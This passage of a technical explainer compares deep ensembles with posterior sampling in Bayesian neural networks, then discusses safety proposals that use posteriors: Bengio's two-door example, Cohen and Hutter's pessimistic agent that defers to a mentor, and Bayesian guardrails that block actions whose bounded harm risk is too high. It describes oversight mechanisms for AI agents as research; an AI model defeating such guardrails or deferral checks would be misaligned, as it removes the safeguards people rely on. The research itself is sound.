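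Wild and colleagues derived a different repulsive method, which provably converges to a unique best distribution with infinitely many members and unlimited training time. The method replaces the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the prior, so it does not converge to the ordinary posterior. They regard the ordinary posterior as one choice among many because, they argue, modern machine learning violates the assumptions that justify Bayes' rule.

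McAfee and Barnes report that even methods with convergence guarantees do not beat ordinary ensembles. They suggest this may be because the posterior has so many peaks. If a network had 1,000 peaks that were equally easy to reach, training from five random starts would reach five different peaks about 99% of the time, so repulsion would rarely be needed to separate them.

The guarantees also provide little assurance for small ensembles. Even with five exact posterior samples, there is a 59% chance that none follows a rule with 10% posterior probability. A more accurate posterior also helps only as much as the prior and the other assumptions behind it allow. He et al. note that their correction makes an ensemble more cautious, which should help when ordinary members are overconfident and can hurt when they are not. Their results on flight delays fit this pattern.

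Repulsion may become more useful as networks grow. D'Angelo and Fortuin cite work in which an ensemble's error approached that of a single network as the number of weights increased, and they suggest that larger networks depend less on their random starts. If so, separate runs of a very large network would increasingly find the same function, and an ordinary ensemble would need another source of variety, such as repulsion.

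## How do ensembles compare with the best available samples from the posterior?

On images like those in the training data, an ensemble of fifty networks improved on a single network's accuracy by about four-fifths as much as the best available posterior samples did. On corrupted images, the ensemble was clearly more accurate than the posterior samples. Both results come from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, in which Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample the posteriors of networks of realistic design. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) describes their experiment as the largest of its kind.

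### Sixty million passes through the data

The main test used ResNet-20, an image network, on CIFAR-10. HMC treats the network's weights as the position of a particle and produces each sample as follows:

1. Give the particle a random push.
2. Follow it for 70,248 small steps, each of which requires a pass through all the training images.
3. Accept the new position with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. Otherwise, leave the particle where it was.

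A sequence of samples made this way is called a *chain*. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains from different random starts. They discarded the first 50 samples of each, when the chain was still settling, and kept the next 240, for a total of 720 networks.

The whole HMC run took over 60 million passes through the training data. Training an ensemble of fifty networks for 500 passes each took 25,000, so HMC needed about 2,400 times as many. Each HMC sample took roughly an hour on the 512 processors, and the full run took about 12 days with three chains running in parallel. The researchers recommend HMC only for studying the posterior, not as a practical method.

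HMC also restricted how the networks could train. Izmailov and colleagues left out *data augmentation*, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image, because it has no clean interpretation in Bayes' rule. All the methods used the same 40,960 of the 50,000 training images. This makes the comparison fair, but ensembles would normally use both augmentation and the rest of the data.

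### How much of the gain did the ensemble recover?

An ensemble can be as accurate as HMC and still make different predictions, so Izmailov and colleagues also measured similarity in two ways. *Agreement* is the share of images to which a method and HMC give the same top label. *Total variation* compares all the probabilities:

total variation = ½ Σ |HMC's probability − the other method's probability|

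where the sum runs over the labels, and the result is an average over images. Suppose HMC gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, while an ensemble gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The top labels agree, but the total variation is 0.2.

The table gives the results on ordinary test images. The bottom row compares one HMC chain with the other two combined, which shows how similar two sets of HMC samples are.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
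|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Ensemble of fifty | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Langevin with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |

The ensemble's share of the benefit is

share = (ensemble − single network) / (HMC − single network)

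The ensemble covered more of the distance from a single network to HMC in accuracy than in how closely its predictions matched HMC's. For accuracy, the share was (88.49 − 83.44) / (89.64 − 83.44), or 81%. The single network's accuracy varied by about a point between runs, which alone could move this share between roughly 77% and 84%. The share was 71% for agreement and 65% for total variation.

Langevin dynamics recovered 95% of the accuracy gain, although its predictions were about as far from HMC's as the ensemble's were. It needed about 10,000 training passes, fewer than the ensemble, but it averages the outputs of 900 networks for each prediction.

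These results support Wilson and Izmailov's view that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than variational inference does. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble also had a lower total variation than two of the Langevin methods on ordinary images, but in their table the ensemble's total variation is slightly higher.

The shares depend on the size of the ensemble and on the training data. In an early draft, Izmailov and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks on all 50,000 images and described it as on par with HMC, which was trained on only 40,960. If so, 22% more data made up for most of the difference. HMC also classified film reviews with better accuracy and log loss than single networks and ensembles, and with similar calibration.

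### Detecting unfamiliar images

The ensemble was nearly as good as HMC at detecting one kind of OOD image. Izmailov and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR-10, then mixed its test images with images from CIFAR-100, which has different labels, or from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They scored each image by the highest probability in the averaged prediction. The *AUC* is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 test image scores higher than a random OOD image, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

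| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

ODIN and Mahalanobis are detectors designed for this task. On SVHN, both beat HMC by far more than HMC beat the ensemble.

The comparison gives no AUC for a single network, so we can't calculate how much of HMC's improvement over one network the ensemble achieved. Measured from 0.5, the level of guessing, the ensemble achieved 99% of HMC's gain on CIFAR-100 and 93% on SVHN, but these percentages include the gain a single network would make over guessing, which is usually large. If a single network scored 0.84 on SVHN, for example, the ensemble's share would be only about a third. The early draft used an ensemble of ten networks and the final paper used fifty, yet both give the same AUCs, so it is unclear how many networks produced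 them.

The test also doesn't show whether disagreement among HMC samples or among ensemble members gives the better warning, because the top probability can be low whether or not the networks disagree. The two methods could have nearly equal AUCs and still differ in how often their networks disagree with one another.

### Worse than a single network

Izmailov and colleagues tested HMC on CIFAR-10 images with the same 16 kinds of corruption that Ovadia and colleagues used, at five strengths. On average, HMC was about as accurate as a single network, and at high strengths it was less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues had expected it to handle distribution shift well.

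| Method, on corrupted images | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Variational inference | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Ensemble of fifty | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Langevin dynamics | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Langevin with momentum and cyclical steps | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| HMC, one chain | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |

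HMC was 0.1 points less accurate than a single network and the ensemble was 5.9 points more accurate, so it is meaningless here to calculate the share of HMC's accuracy benefit that the ensemble captured (the formula gives about −4,600%). The ensemble did cover 52% of the distance from a single network to HMC in agreement and 57% in total variation, but these percentages measure similarity to HMC, which was less accurate than the ensemble.

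Izmailov and colleagues suggest that approximate Bayesian methods may do well on corrupted images because they approximate the posterior poorly. The results in the table fit this explanation only roughly. Plain Langevin dynamics was the most accurate method and resembled HMC less than the cyclical version did. But a further refinement of the cyclical method was less accurate, at 73.4%, even though it resembled HMC slightly less.

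Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, repeated the comparison with smaller networks and ensembles of ten. *Covariate shift* is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. On handwritten digits with added fog or extra brightness, one HMC version did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, one network design did nearly 20 points worse with HMC than with ordinary training, but another did about equally well with both. On a new set of natural photographs, HMC beat a single network but still did much worse than the ensemble.

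They report that HMC also did poorly when the training data contained spurious correlations. Of their tests, this is the closest to misgeneralisation, because a spurious correlation is a proxy. Fog and noise make images harder to recognise, but they do not make the intended rule and a proxy predict different labels, so the corruption results provide little evidence about which rule HMC would favour.

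### Dead pixels

The follow-up traces much of the problem to weights that the training data never constrain. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. Each hidden unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the weights on these pixels have no effect during training. Like the second weight in the earlier linear example, they keep their full prior spread in the posterior, whereas ordinary training with weight decay shrinks them to zero.

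The difference matters when corruption brightens the corners. Suppose each weight on 100 dead pixels has a prior standard deviation of 0.3, and every dead pixel goes from 0 to 1. A hidden unit then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √100 = 3. The change would not affect a network with zero weights on those pixels.

Averaging over many samples would remove this noise if the network were linear, because the extra inputs average to zero. But hidden units are not linear. For example, a ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose its normal input is 1, and the noise adds 3 in one sample and subtracts 3 in another. The outputs are 4 and 0, so their mean is 2 instead of 1, and later layers receive the distorted value.

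Izmailov and colleagues prove that if a weight never affects the training predictions, and the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, its posterior distribution is the same as its prior. This is because the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, and the likelihood does not depend on that weight. The result holds for the exact posterior, so a better sampler would not remove the problem.

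Dead pixels are only the simplest case. Suppose two pixels are always equal in training. A hidden unit's response to them is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

If two pixels x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights stays random. When corruption makes the pixels differ, that random difference affects the output. Any fixed linear relationship between inputs has the same effect, and natural images contain many relationships that hold approximately, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. HMC was more than 5 points more accurate than a single network on the original CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily pixelated versions it was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%.

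The proposed remedy is a prior that gives a low variance to first-layer weights in directions along which the training inputs do not vary. If the standard deviation of the weights on the dead pixels were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the extra input in the example would have a standard deviation of 0.1. A second prior also keeps the sum of each hidden unit's weights near zero. Adding c to every pixel changes the unit's input by c times that sum, so this constraint limits the effect of fog and brightness, which raise many pixels together. The first prior made HMC more accurate under covariate shift, and the second improved it further. Priors that simply allow more extreme weights did not help.

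This remedy could make disagreement a worse warning signal. When networks respond randomly to something new in the input, their average prediction gets worse, but they also disagree, which can alert a person. A prior that suppresses the random responses also suppresses the disagreement. That is worthwhile when the new thing is fog, but one might prefer to keep the disagreement when a coin is in a new place.

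### Cold posteriors

Sampling from a sharpened version of the posterior is another way to reduce random variation in the weights. With a *temperature* T, the distribution becomes

p_T(w|D) ∝ [p(D|w) p(w)]^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and any lower temperature gives a *cold posterior*. If the ordinary posterior for a weight is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then T = 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. As T approaches zero, samples concentrate at the posterior's highest peak.

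In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks needed a cold posterior to predict well, and did worse than a single network when they used the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues reran the sampling code from that work and found that the need for a cold posterior depended on data augmentation.

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
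| With augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Without augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |

Augmentation effectively increases the amount of data, but the formula for the posterior doesn't account for this. Lowering the temperature may compensate by giving the data more weight. At T = 0.1, augmentation added about 6 points of accuracy, nearly as much as HMC gained over a single network. A developer who gives up augmentation to sample the posterior exactly could therefore lose about as much accuracy as the sampling adds.

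Cold posteriors may still help with noisy images. Izmailov and colleagues added strong random noise to handwritten digits and found that an ordinary network classified nearly 60% correctly, compared with around 20% for an individual HMC sample. HMC at a low temperature (T = 0.001) did about as well as ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that individual HMC samples fit the training data less well than trained networks do, and that averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. The dead-pixel explanation is also consistent with the result, since a low temperature shrinks unconstrained weights too.

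The improvement did not extend to most other shifts. In the follow-up, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but did worse on images with added brightness or stripes. On average, it barely improved accuracy.

A low temperature is also a disadvantage for misgeneralisation if the reason for sampling is to find less probable rules, because it tends to make them rarer among the samples. Suppose two rules fit the data, each corresponds to a single setting of the weights, and their posterior odds are nine to one. At T = 0.5 the odds become 81 to one, so the less probable rule falls from 10% of samples to about 1%. In a real network, the temperature also changes how much weight space each rule occupies, so the effect could be smaller or larger.

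### Did HMC sample the posterior?

HMC's poor results on corrupted images might mean that it failed to sample the posterior. According to singular learning theory, networks generalise because simple rules occupy much more of weight space than complex ones. If so, faithful samples should favour simple rules at least as strongly as ordinary training does, and it would be surprising if they generalised worse. Sharma and colleagues (2023) have also questioned whether the chains fully explored the posterior, as Jordahn and colleagues note.

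The main check was R̂, a statistic that compares the variance of samples pooled from all the chains with the average variance within each chain. If the chains cover the same range, R̂ is close to 1. If a weight stays near −3 in one chain and near 3 in another, with a variance of 1 in each, the pooled variance is 10 and R̂ is far above 1.

Izmailov and colleagues calculated R̂ for the predicted probabilities and for the weights. For predictions, it was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. For weights, it was usually small, but some weights had very large values. The chains therefore *mixed* well in their predictions, meaning that each chain alone covered nearly the same range as all three together, but they did not mix fully in their weights.

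The objection is that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so the weights need to mix, not just the predictions. Chains could produce a similar variety of predictions and still spend too much time in small regions of weight space and too little in large ones. If networks in the small regions generalise worse, that would explain the results.

Some of the evidence weakens this objection. HMC generalised better than both the single network and the ensemble on uncorrupted test images, so its samples cannot all have been bad. Large R̂ values for the weights are also partly expected, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. These values suggest that each chain stayed in its own part of weight space, not that the chains jumped between regions too freely. HMC's acceptance step makes a freely moving chain spend time in each region in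 proportion to its probability. Chains that stayed in their own regions could still distort those proportions, because their starting points would decide which regions appear.

The dead-pixel result gives a separate reason to expect poor robustness even from perfect samples. Bayes' rule gives the best possible predictions on average only if the prior and the other assumptions describe the problems one actually meets. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for log loss. No predictor does better than the Bayesian average on tasks drawn from the prior it assumes, but the best predictor changes if the tasks come from another distribution. The bell-curve prior that gives random weights to dead pixels was chosen for convenience and need not reflect anyone's beliefs.

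However, good mixing in predictions doesn't prove that the chains have explored the whole posterior. Suppose the coin rule has 10% of the posterior probability, but all three chains start in the region for "head right" and never leave it. Their predictions would match and R̂ would be 1. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule out a large region that every chain has missed. They also calculated R̂ for predictions on ordinary test images, not on corrupted ones, where HMC's results were most surprising. On corrupted images, one chain gave a different top label from the other two combined 14% of the time, compared with 6% on ordinary images.

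HMC's weakness to noise is therefore probably a real property of the posterior under this prior. It is much less certain whether the samples contain different rules in the right proportions, and we would need to know those proportions in a case such as CoinRun.

### Adding a posterior around each member

Methods such as the Laplace approximation describe one peak of the posterior in detail, while an ensemble contains one network from each of several peaks. Jordahn and colleagues tested whether combining the two works better than either alone. They trained each network design 30 times, fitted an approximate posterior around every trained network, and formed ensembles of up to 20. Their data included images, film-review sentiment and properties of molecules.

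The comparison covers three approximations to the posterior. *SWAG* keeps training at a constant step size and fits a bell curve to the weights visited. The second method uses the Laplace approximation to fit a bell curve over the final layer's weights only. The third passes that second bell curve through a *normalising flow*, a trainable function that can give it a more complex shape. The comparison also includes *SWA*, which uses only the centre of SWAG's bell curve and so doesn't represent uncertainty in the weights.

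The table gives each method's average rank on log loss, where 1 is the best of the five.

| Members | Ordinary | SWA | SWAG | Laplace | Laplace with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

An approximate posterior helped a lot with one network, but the ordinary ensemble had the best average rank with ten or more. SWA came second, ahead of SWAG, which suggests that moving to the centre of SWAG's bell curve was useful but sampling around it was not. Adding members improved every method, but it improved the Bayesian versions less than the ordinary ensemble.

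One possible reason is that large ensembles already make less confident predictions than a single network. In the HMC study, averaged predictions tended to be less confident than their accuracy justified, while a single network was overconfident. Spreading each member out lowers confidence further, which corrects a single network's overconfidence but can make an ensemble underconfident.

On OOD data, however, such as house numbers shown to networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ensembles of Bayesian networks did slightly better than ordinary ensembles, but often made worse predictions on familiar data. Someone who wants a warning signal might accept that trade-off. Ranks show which method was better but not by how much, so they can't be used to calculate a share of the benefit. The approximations were also local and fairly crude, so their failure to help large ensembles doesn't show that exact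 sampling would fail too.

### Networks trained to imitate Bayes' rule

A *prior-data fitted network* (PFN) lets researchers compare a network with a known Bayesian answer. Developers first train it on artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior. It then takes a whole new dataset as input, such as a table of patients with their diagnoses, and predicts the label of a new case without further training. The predictions that minimise its training loss are the Bayesian averages for that prior, so a perfect PFN would do Bayesian inference in a single pass.

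Hülskamp and colleagues tested how close a real PFN's predictions come to those from posterior sampling. They made artificial datasets with labels generated by a small random neural network, then computed reference predictions for each dataset by running 24 sampling chains with recent methods by Sommer and colleagues. The PFN's predictions were almost as good as the reference, and the small gap was largest for dataset sizes that had been rare in its training.

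They then trained several PFNs separately and looked at where they disagreed. The average member's error relative to the Bayesian answer splits into two parts:

average error = error of the averaged prediction + gain from averaging

The gain from averaging depends only on how the members differ, so we can estimate it without knowing the Bayesian answer. The members share the error that remains after averaging, and measuring that error requires a reference. This decomposition is the log-loss version of the earlier identity for squared error.

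More training data did not make the members agree completely. As the number of artificial datasets grew beyond about 10,000, the rate at which two members chose different labels fell from 9.1% to 7.6% for one design and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Most of the disagreement was on a small share of inputs, probably ones that the prior rarely produces.

To see whether sampling could do better than an ensemble, Hülskamp and colleagues treated the PFN's own weights as uncertain. Using Sommer and colleagues' pSMILE sampler, they started a sampling chain from each ensemble member and averaged the resulting networks. The table shows the gains in log probability on 30 real classification datasets with 1,000 examples as input. The last column is the ensemble's gain divided by the sum of the two gains.

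| Model | Ensemble's gain over its average member | Further gain from sampling | Ensemble's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 1.5 million weights | 3.10% | 0.27% | 92% |
| Small, 2 million | 2.89% | 0.37% | 89% |
| Medium, 7.5 million | 2.67% | 0.07% | 97% |
| Large, 9 million | 1.69% | 0.27% | 86% |

With 10,000 examples, the share was between 85% and 97%. The ensembles had eight members, or four for the largest model. Another sampler did not reliably improve on the ensemble, even after an extensive search for good settings. A variational method, which needs only one training run, improved the tiny model almost as much as the ensemble did. It helped the larger models much less and gave no benefit with 10,000 examples.

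The ensemble's advantage persisted in models with 27.5 million weights. An ensemble of eight, each trained for 27.5% of the usual number of steps, scored 1552 on a rating scale where the official model scored 1575, a difference within the margin of error. Training the eight in parallel took about 37% of the official model's training time, but more than twice as many steps in total.

These figures give the ensemble's gain as a share of the best tested method's gain, not the exact posterior's. The researchers also made the posterior in this experiment broader than the ordinary one, which would shrink to the best-fitting settings with unlimited artificial data. More importantly, every chain started from an ensemble member and mostly explored nearby settings. If all eight members had missed a rule, the sampler would probably have missed it too, and the ensemble's share would have looked just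 as high.

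## What could posterior sampling catch that a small ensemble would miss?

Posterior sampling could find a hypothesis that fits the data but is too improbable to turn up among five trained networks. A *hypothesis* here is one complete explanation of the data, such as a computer program or a setting of a network's weights. Missing such a hypothesis matters most when it predicts a disaster. Bengio's safety proposal depends on finding these, because it would let an AI system act only if no plausible hypothesis predicts harm.

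Bengio (2023), in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, gave the example of a robot in front of two doors. Two theories fit everything it has seen so far:

| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | People die | The robot gets cake |
| Theory B | The robot gets cake | Nothing happens |

Suppose the theories are equally likely and training picks one at random. A robot that has learned theory B goes left, and people die if A is true. The probability that the robot learns B and A is true is 25%. A robot that considers both theories goes right.

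A small ensemble would usually be enough if each network had an even chance of learning theory A, because at least one of five networks would learn it 97% of the time. But if theory A has a posterior probability of 1%, five posterior samples will include it only 5% of the time.

### The 2024 dispute

In 2024, AI safety researchers argued online about whether the Bayesian part of Bengio's proposal adds anything to an ordinary ensemble. The sceptics held that an ensemble is a small set of posterior samples, which is at best approximately true. They added that a posterior over ordinary neural networks would contain the same spurious rules that ordinary training learns. If some other prior would favour better rules, developers could adjust ordinary training to favour them too.

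The sceptics also thought that a system that heeded very improbable hypotheses would never do anything. For example, one hypothesis is that harm occurs whenever a person would not understand what was happening. It fits any data in which people understood the harmless outcomes, and it may not be especially improbable. A system that avoided every action that would be harmful under this hypothesis could not carry out any plan too complicated for people to follow.

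Defenders of the Bayesian approach replied that a posterior lets developers choose how probable a hypothesis must be before the system takes it into account, and vary this with the stakes. The sceptics answered that developers can already vary the threshold on an ordinary classifier or ensemble. But that threshold applies to the predicted probability of harm, and is a poor substitute for a threshold on the probability of hypotheses. In an ensemble of five equally weighted models, each model carries 20% of the weight, so developers can't use it to consider every hypothesis with a probability of at least 1%.

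The defenders also suggested that a Bayesian method might cover the posterior with far less computing than a huge ensemble, and might be easier to prove theorems about. It might also make it easier to condition on rare events, for example to work out what would follow if a system carried out one particular complex plan. If that plan occurs in one of every 10,000 simulated futures, researchers using simulation alone would need about 10,000 runs to see it once.

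The defenders responded to the fear of paralysis by pointing out that a system can give every complete hypothesis a low probability and still give a high probability to what they have in common. Nobody can guess the floor plan of a randomly chosen building, but almost every plausible plan has a door. This answers the worry that there are too many hypotheses to satisfy, but not the sceptics' example, in which a single hypothesis rules out everything new.

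One defender of the Bayesian approach conceded that, with an ordinary network prior, a Bayesian learner should behave much like a large ensemble. The same defender also conceded that its benefits remain speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to analyse. Both sides therefore accepted that the comparison depends on ensemble size and the prior.

### How many samples would be enough?

If a hypothesis has posterior probability a, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is

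(1 − a)^N

| Posterior probability of the hypothesis | Chance that 5 samples include it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, a unanimous vote from a few samples establishes little. Suppose five posterior samples all classify an action as harmless. If hypotheses with a combined probability of 45% classified it as harmful, five samples would still all classify it as harmless about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the vote therefore rules out only a combined probability above 45% for the hypotheses that classify the action as harmful. A hundred unanimous samples would rule out a combined probability above 3%.

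The sceptics appealed to *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the average of N independent samples is likely to be from the true average. For values between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample average is too low by t or more is at most

e^(−2Nt²)

Setting the bound from Hoeffding's inequality to 5% gives a margin of 0.55 for five samples and 0.12 for a hundred. The sceptics cited the inequality to argue that an ensemble can establish probabilities down to about 1/N. It is too weak to support this, because the margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Their conclusion is still about right, because the calculation for unanimous votes gives roughly 3/N.

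Whether 3/N is good enough depends on the acceptable risk. A hypothesis that has 1% of the posterior and predicts certain harm adds one percentage point to the average probability of harm. Missing it matters little if a 5% risk is acceptable, but a great deal if the limit is one in 10,000. The sceptics accepted that an ensemble cannot reach such low probabilities. They expected other problems to arise first, in particular that hypotheses like the one about human understanding would always predict some harm.

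The number of samples needed can grow quickly. In the earlier example from singular learning theory, 10,000 training examples favoured the simpler of two rules by a factor of about 100. Suppose the same factor applied in CoinRun, and the prior odds were already nine to one in favour of "head right". The coin rule would then have about 0.1% of the posterior, and it would take around 2,700 exact samples to have a 95% chance of including it. If training found the rule a tenth as often as exact sampling, which is within the margin of error that Mingard and colleagues found, the same chance would require about 27,000 training runs.

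Using the same ensemble for longer does not help, because if all five members lack the coin rule, they lack it on every level the agent plays.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Some theorems show what a system could guarantee if it had the whole posterior. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that avoids new kinds of disaster without a definition of disaster. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, programs that predict the next observation and reward after each action. At each step, the agent does the following:

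1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a share β of the total, such as 95%.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these world-models predicts.
3. It follows the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest. If every plan's worst case is zero, or if a trusted mentor seems likely to do much better, it lets the mentor choose.

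Let E be an event that has never happened, such as some catastrophe. The theorem states that the agent will never cause E for the first time, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The constant c is the prior probability of a pessimistic variant, divided by w. This variant makes the same predictions as the true world-model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever.

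The proof relies on the variant staying among the agent's top world-models. As long as E has not happened, the variant and the true world-model predict the data equally well, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at c. The true world-model's posterior is also unlikely to fall far, since the chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its prior is at most 1/k. If β is high enough, the variant therefore remains in the set, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

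Under Bayes' rule, when the data come from the true hypothesis, 1/posterior for that hypothesis does not increase on average, which limits how far the posterior can fall. Cohen and Hutter compare 1/posterior to a share price. If such a price had more than a 1/k chance of rising by a factor of k, one could make money on average by buying the share and selling it after the rise.

Suppose, for example, that the true world-model has a prior of 1% and the variant has a prior of 0.1%. To keep the chance of causing E below 5%, β must be at least 99.995%. The agent then has to consider hypotheses with a posterior as low as 0.005%, and it would need about 60,000 posterior samples for a 95% chance of drawing a hypothesis with that posterior. Ordinary training would probably be even less likely to find the variant, because data in which E never happens don't train a network to predict that E would end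 all reward.

The theorem requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true world-model, with nonzero prior probability, and programs complex enough to recognise E. In practice nobody knows w or c, so nobody can calculate a safe value of β. Cohen and Hutter note, however, that letting the mentor act for a while at the start would usually raise the probability of the true world-model. They also acknowledge that the agent is intractable except with very simple hypotheses.

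"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" partly addresses the worry that an agent that heeds very improbable hypotheses would be too cautious to be useful. It proves that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches its mentor's, while the probability that the agent defers to the mentor approaches zero. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will outperform the mentor, which is what we would want from a system that makes plans people can't understand.

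### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies a similar idea to an agent that learns by copying a person, the demonstrator. The hypotheses are policies the demonstrator might be following. The agent keeps a *top set* of these policies. A policy is included if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and every policy ranked above it. A smaller α admits more policies and makes the agent more cautious.

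The agent gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it. These minimums add up to less than 1 unless the policies agree exactly, and the agent asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one policy gives "left" 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The agent goes left with probability 0.2, right with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.7.

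The true policy stays in the top set for ever with a probability of at least

1 − α / w

where w is now the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy. While the true policy is in the set, the agent never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rare over time, and that events which would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control remain unlikely with the agent in control. The environment must not treat the agent's actions differently from the demonstrator's.

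The bounds are very loose. With two possible actions, a w of 1% and an α of 0.0005, which together keep the true policy in the set with 95% probability, the bound would still hold if the agent asked for help at every one of the first 38 trillion steps. In practice, the agent can ask far less often. In a simulation with 531,441 possible policies, it learned to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three-eighths of the steps, so the agent asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

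The simulation favoured the agent because the demonstrator's true policy was one of the 531,441. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption infeasible in many real settings, since no computer model of a person is exact. They expect a close approximation may be enough, but don't prove it.

Replacing the posterior with an ensemble gives a practical version of this agent. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator deferred to a demonstrator under conditions that included disagreement among the members of an ensemble, and became more robust. The theorem does not cover that system, because there is no guarantee that any member of the ensemble is close to the true policy.

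### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the posterior in a *guardrail*, a check that blocks a proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. Each theory τ predicts a probability of harm h(τ) for the action. The aim is to find an upper bound on h(τ*), where τ* is the unknown true theory.

The simplest version assumes that the observations are independent draws from τ*, and that τ* has nonzero prior probability. With enough data, τ* will have a higher posterior probability than any other theory. Now choose the theory τ̃ that has the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Then

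P(τ*|D) h(τ*) ≤ P(τ̃|D) h(τ̃) ≤ P(τ*|D) h(τ̃)

The left inequality holds because τ̃ has the highest product, and the right one because τ* has the highest posterior. Dividing by P(τ*|D) gives h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), so the cautious theory's estimate is an upper bound on the true risk. The result does not establish how much data is enough.

An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues take the highest harm estimate from any theory in the same kind of top set that the imitation agent uses. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, τ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is at least the true risk at every step. The proof again relies on the posterior probability of τ* not falling too far. As long as τ* stays in the top set, the highest estimate in the set can't be lower than the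 estimate from τ*.

An invented example shows how much depends on α:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 4% | 90% |
| D | 1% | 0% |

The average risk estimate over all four theories is about 4%. With α = 0.1, the top set contains only A and B, and the highest estimate is 2%. With α = 0.02, C joins the set and the highest estimate rises to 90%. A guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 10% would allow the action if it used the average or the smaller set, and block it if it used the larger set. Only using the larger set prevents the harm if C is true, but there is a 96% chance that C is false and the guardrail has blocked the action because of a wrong theory. Five posterior samples would include C 18% of the time.

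Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small gambling problem. An agent chose among ten options to get high rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. The test used 1,024 equally probable hypotheses about what determined the rewards, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked too little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

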